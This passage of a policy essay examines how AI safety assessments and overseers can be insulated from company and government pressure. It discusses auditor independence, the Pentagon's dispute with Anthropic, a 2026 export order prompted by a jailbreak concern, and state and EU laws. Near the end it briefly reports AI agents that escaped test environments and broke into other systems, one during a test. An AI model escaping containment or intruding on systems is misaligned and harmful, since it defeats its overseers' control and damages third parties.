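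Accountants faced this problem at the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed a law in 2002 that barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The law also made auditors wait a year before taking certain senior jobs at a client, and it put a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, in charge of hiring them.

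### Can a company choose its own assessor?

Under these rules, the company still picks the assessor. An organisation that takes no fee and owns no shares may still want to be invited to the next investigation, as METR's researchers acknowledged. For a group that studies frontier models, access to them matters more than money, and only a few companies can provide it.

The best evidence on this question comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose results Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the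 measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Safety assessors are unlikely to invent results as crudely as some of the auditors did. But they make many more judgements that nobody can check by measurement, and a wish to please the company could affect all of these even if nobody lies.

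An assessor chosen by the company can still do honest and valuable work, as Wijk and colleagues did. The greater danger is in how the company selects assessors. If it can choose among five capable groups and renew only the agreements it likes, it will gradually exclude the most critical group, even if all five are honest.

A company could keep a veto for real security problems without controlling the choice of assessor. Suppose an independent panel draws three names at random from a list of eight qualified assessors. The company may strike out one without giving a reason, and the panel picks from the other two. The agreement with the chosen assessor would last two years, and the company could end it early only for a serious breach of the rules. The panel could also ask a second assessor to repeat one assessment in five, as the researchers in Gujarat did with their measurements. There may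 not yet be eight qualified organisations, so the panel would probably have to start with a shorter list.

### An industry standards body

Someone would have to run and fund such a system. Anthropic said in September that it would fund Accenture's evaluators directly, but that pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc notes that neither source existed yet. One proposal is an industry-wide standards body, which could write common rules on access, redaction and publication, and collect money from the companies to pay assessors.

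AI companies have pooled small sums before. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research, with contributions from the companies and several charities. A standards body would need far more, and it could not rely on gifts. If it charged each member 0.5 per cent of its spending on compute, for example, a company that spent $20 billion a year on compute would pay $100 million. The fee would grow with the company, and no member could cut an assessor's budget in response to a bad report.

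American nuclear power companies created a body of this kind, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its members fund it, and it inspects and grades their plants. The companies had strong reason to take it seriously because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. Its grades also affect what they pay for insurance. But the institute keeps its reports confidential, so it puts pressure on managers without giving the public much information. AI companies also compete more directly than electricity companies did, and one might gain customers from a rival's bad grade.

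The main risk is that the companies would control the body as they now control the assessors. They could appoint its directors, write easy standards and call the result independent. Most of the directors should therefore come from outside the industry, and members should commit funding for several years at a time. The body should also publish its assessors' reports, with any redactions marked and explained. Its rules would still apply only to companies that joined. A company that stayed out would save the fee and avoid the scrutiny, and the body could do little in response except publish a list of members.

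## Governments as a source of pressure and of accountability

Unlike an industry standards body, a government can make its rules compulsory, demand documents, impose fines and take a product off the market. No other outsider can do all of this to a frontier AI company, so public accountability for the company's safety programme will probably require government oversight.

But governments also buy AI for their armed forces and want their own companies to beat foreign ones, and some officials take criticism badly. If a safety team concludes that a model makes too many mistakes to control weapons, a regulator might ask to see the evidence, while a defence ministry that wants the weapons might threaten to cancel the company's contracts. Both could truthfully claim to act for an elected government. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to deal with the US government in both roles.

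### The Pentagon's demand

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system kills without a person making the decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in those terms, because once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the military's prompts or shut the model down.

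In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans when they wrote the existing laws. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

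On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

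Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum had called Anthropic hostile, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract wording.

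### Who should set the limits?

Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Michael also had a practical worry that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. He later said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) likewise objects to a supplier of essential military technology keeping control over lawful uses of it.

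The democratic part of this argument is strong. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A company that chose which military operations its software could support would have an alarming amount of power, and the next company with that power might have worse aims than Anthropic.

However, the argument mainly supports buying from another supplier, which the Department was free to do. It does not justify making a contractor that produces army boots stop using Claude for its accounts. Congress is also elected, like the president, and the Cato Institute argues that it should settle the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If it did, AI companies would have less reason to write their own limits, and the military would have less reason to complain that a private company has a veto.

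Part of the dispute was technical. Elected officials may have the right to decide what error rate is acceptable in a weapon, but their decision does not change how often Claude makes mistakes. Insulation should protect findings such as an honest estimate of that rate.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviewed each designation. The first law, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation under this law on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law allows. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had a secret way into deployed models. It conceded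 that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings people cannot fully inspect.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, made under a 2018 law, by two votes to one on 25 September. The law refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and the majority held that it requires no bad motive. In their view, the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

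The majority's reasoning could also apply to alignment research. Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Department cannot use old versions forever, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Alignment researchers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests. On this reading, that training could help make a company a security risk if the military wanted the model to do what it refused.

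Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s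 Case Next?*, 2026). For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

In practice the ban is narrower than Hegseth announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* notes that government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department. The government has also been inconsistent. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and in September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

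Anthropic kept both restrictions despite the pressure, but it presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as a result. The pressure may have a larger effect on other companies. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the government cut ties with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival that had won the business. It is unclear from the court record whether OpenAI would have asked for more safeguards if the government had not just punished Anthropic for seeking them.

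### The export order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence.

The Commerce Department restricted two families of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Letting a foreigner use a model can count as an export even inside the United States, so Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched only days earlier. Anthropic instead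 switched both models off for everyone late on a Friday (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites the difficulty of restricting access by nationality alone.

The government was apparently concerned about a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. But Lutnick's letter gave no details, according to The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026). On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Both models returned on 1 July.

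The order overrode Anthropic's judgement that the models were ready for release. That could be good, because a government can consider harm to people outside the company. If the jailbreak was serious, stopping the models for 18 days may have prevented damage.

But a safety team learns very little from an order without details. The team needs to know which attack succeeded, how much harm it could have done and what result would satisfy the government. Otherwise it can't tell whether its own test missed something or the government was mistaken. Any foreign researchers on the team also lost access to the models, just when the company had most reason to study them. And if a company fears that officials will withdraw a product because of one published jailbreak, it may publish fewer jailbreaks.

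### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this request and the order to Anthropic together amounted to a licensing system.

OpenAI's safety staff might have recommended starting with a few users anyway, but a government request adds a decision-maker whose standards are not in OpenAI's framework.

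A government request is hard to refuse when the government can issue an order instead. It is also harder to challenge than an order, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to take to court. Over time, managers may start to ask what officials will accept rather than what the tests show. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders could not compare its standards with OpenAI's.

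### What the laws require

State and European laws affect safety programmes more predictably because companies can read them in advance. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require large AI companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act also gives the European Commission power over the models themselves.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
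|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main threshold | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Strictest duties for models trained with more than about 10²⁵ computing operations |
| Safety plan | Published | Published | Given to the Commission |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under a voluntary code |
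| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws apply only to companies that train very large models, using more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 also requires a report with each new model, forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects some whistleblowers. California's attorney general enforces it and also oversees the OpenAI Foundation as a charity. New York has opened registration for the companies its law will cover.

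SB 53 makes safety frameworks partly binding by letting the state fine large companies that do not follow their own. This only slightly reduces the problem of promises that become expensive to keep. In the earlier release example, the delay needed to keep the promise cost $0.6 billion, 600 times as much as a $1 million fine. A company with a yearly turnover of $50 billion could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, which is large enough to affect the decision. The state fines matter more when a violation would also embarrass the company or lead to private lawsuits.

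Enforcing companies' own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that has written "we will test for ten days" can break the law by testing for two, but it could probably avoid that risk by writing "we will test appropriately" instead. Legislators could prevent this by setting some minimum requirements themselves, such as who must sign a release decision and which records the company must keep.

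Illinois has gone further with a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These companies will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by refusing to let outside reviewers in. But an annual audit will usually come after the release decisions it examines. If companies choose and pay their auditors, they may also get favourable reports, as factories in Gujarat did.

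Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over AI agents that escaped test environments and broke into other systems. The investigations could show whether the EU's law covers unreleased models. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption applies to such tests. If they are right, the Commission could still act over a chatbot on sale, but perhaps not over the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. California's law partly covers unreleased models, since it requires large companies to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

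No federal law imposes comparable duties. In September, Trump relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord, and asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. His administration has not said how it will check whether companies keep to the agreement.

### Do large companies want these rules?

Economists have long suspected that companies support regulation when it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep newcomers out. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) applies this suspicion to AI, noting that large American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download erode their commercial advantage.

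Fixed costs can produce this effect without anyone intending it. A law that costs $20 million a year to comply with takes 4 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.04 per cent from one that earns $50 billion. The design of a rule can matter even more. For example, a company can meet a duty to monitor every user and withdraw a dangerous model within a day if it runs the model on its own machines, but not if it has let people download the files.

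The $500 million threshold exempts small companies from most of the duties in the California and New York laws, so this objection is fairly weak against them. It is stronger against licensing, because a newcomer might have to wait months for permission while established companies kept selling. But a company's self-interest in a rule does not show that the rule is bad. Downloadable models are harder to withdraw, and a law that did not account for this would miss a real danger. Legislators should ask the companies that favour a rule what it would cost them, and look for a cheaper way for smaller competitors to provide the same evidence of safety.

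### Overseers need insulation too

The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in an article carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Under the plan, they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre six months before.

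The centre was already weak. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. Since then the head of its parent institute has also run the centre. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation, at least 20 times the centre's budget.

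Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. A White House in a dispute with one company could also press the centre to find fault with that company's models. Others argued that a direct line to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. They may be right, since even good tests are of little use if nobody with power reads the results.

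None of these reports shows that anyone has altered a finding, but when the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether someone has. Its staff are in much the same position as a company's safety team whose budget, leaders and publications all depend on people with an interest in the results.

Congress could protect the centre in some of the ways companies can protect their own teams. It could give the centre a multi-year budget and its director a fixed term. It could also require the centre to publish its results by a set date, with any redactions marked. The White House could still choose which dangers the centre studied first, but could not edit its findings. To keep the centre accountable, a congressional committee could question the director, and outside scientists could repeat a sample of its tests. A company should also be able to reply publicly to a result it thinks is wrong.

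### Telling accountability from pressure

Officials who want to punish a company can describe the punishment as safety oversight, and a company that dislikes oversight can call it political pressure. Four questions help distinguish safety oversight from political pressure.

1. Did an existing law clearly give these officials this power for this purpose?
2. Have they given specific reasons that the company can check against evidence?
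3. Can the public read the decision and the reasons, apart from details that would help an attacker?
4. Can the company appeal to somebody independent, soon enough for the result to matter?

The questions test the procedure rather than the decision. An official can be right or wrong about a model whether or not they follow every step. But a safety team can learn from even a mistaken decision if it comes with reasons and a right of appeal, whereas if the decision is unexplained, the team can only try to please whoever made it.

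The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic does badly on most of these questions. Judges disagree about whether the law allowed the designations, but Judge Lin found nothing in the 2010 law that let the Secretary stop other agencies from using Claude or make contractors end unrelated business. The stated reasons changed during the dispute, from concern about a backdoor in the models to a lack of trust. Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions publicly, but Anthropic did not see the documents behind the first designation until after it sued. Anthropic could appeal, and one appeal succeeded, but only after the punishment had begun. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

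The Department's treatment of Anthropic was mostly pressure rather than accountability. If the Department had just bought its AI from another company, it would have passed the test, because any customer can decline terms it dislikes. The EFF, a digital-rights group, thinks the government singled Anthropic out with arbitrary rules and sanctions, and cites both the designation and a wider pattern of treatment.

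The June export order is harder to judge. It had a recognised legal basis in export-control law, and a jailbreak is a proper safety concern. However, nobody had used that law on an AI model in this way before, and the order came ten days after the president had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The government also did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, so the public first learned of it from Anthropic. US export law exempts such decisions from most of the usual court review, so a company can only appeal within the Commerce Department or bring a constitutional claim.

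The order's purpose therefore fits accountability, though its procedure was closer to pressure. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

A law could provide for this without slowing the government down in an emergency. Officials could suspend a model immediately but would have to show the evidence within two days to the company's safety staff, including foreign nationals who have passed security checks. An independent panel with technical advisers would decide within ten days whether to continue the suspension. The government would publish the order and its reasons within a month, leaving out the instructions for the jailbreak. In June, such a law would have given Anthropic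 a decision about a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls, and other companies would have learned which weakness to look for in their own models.
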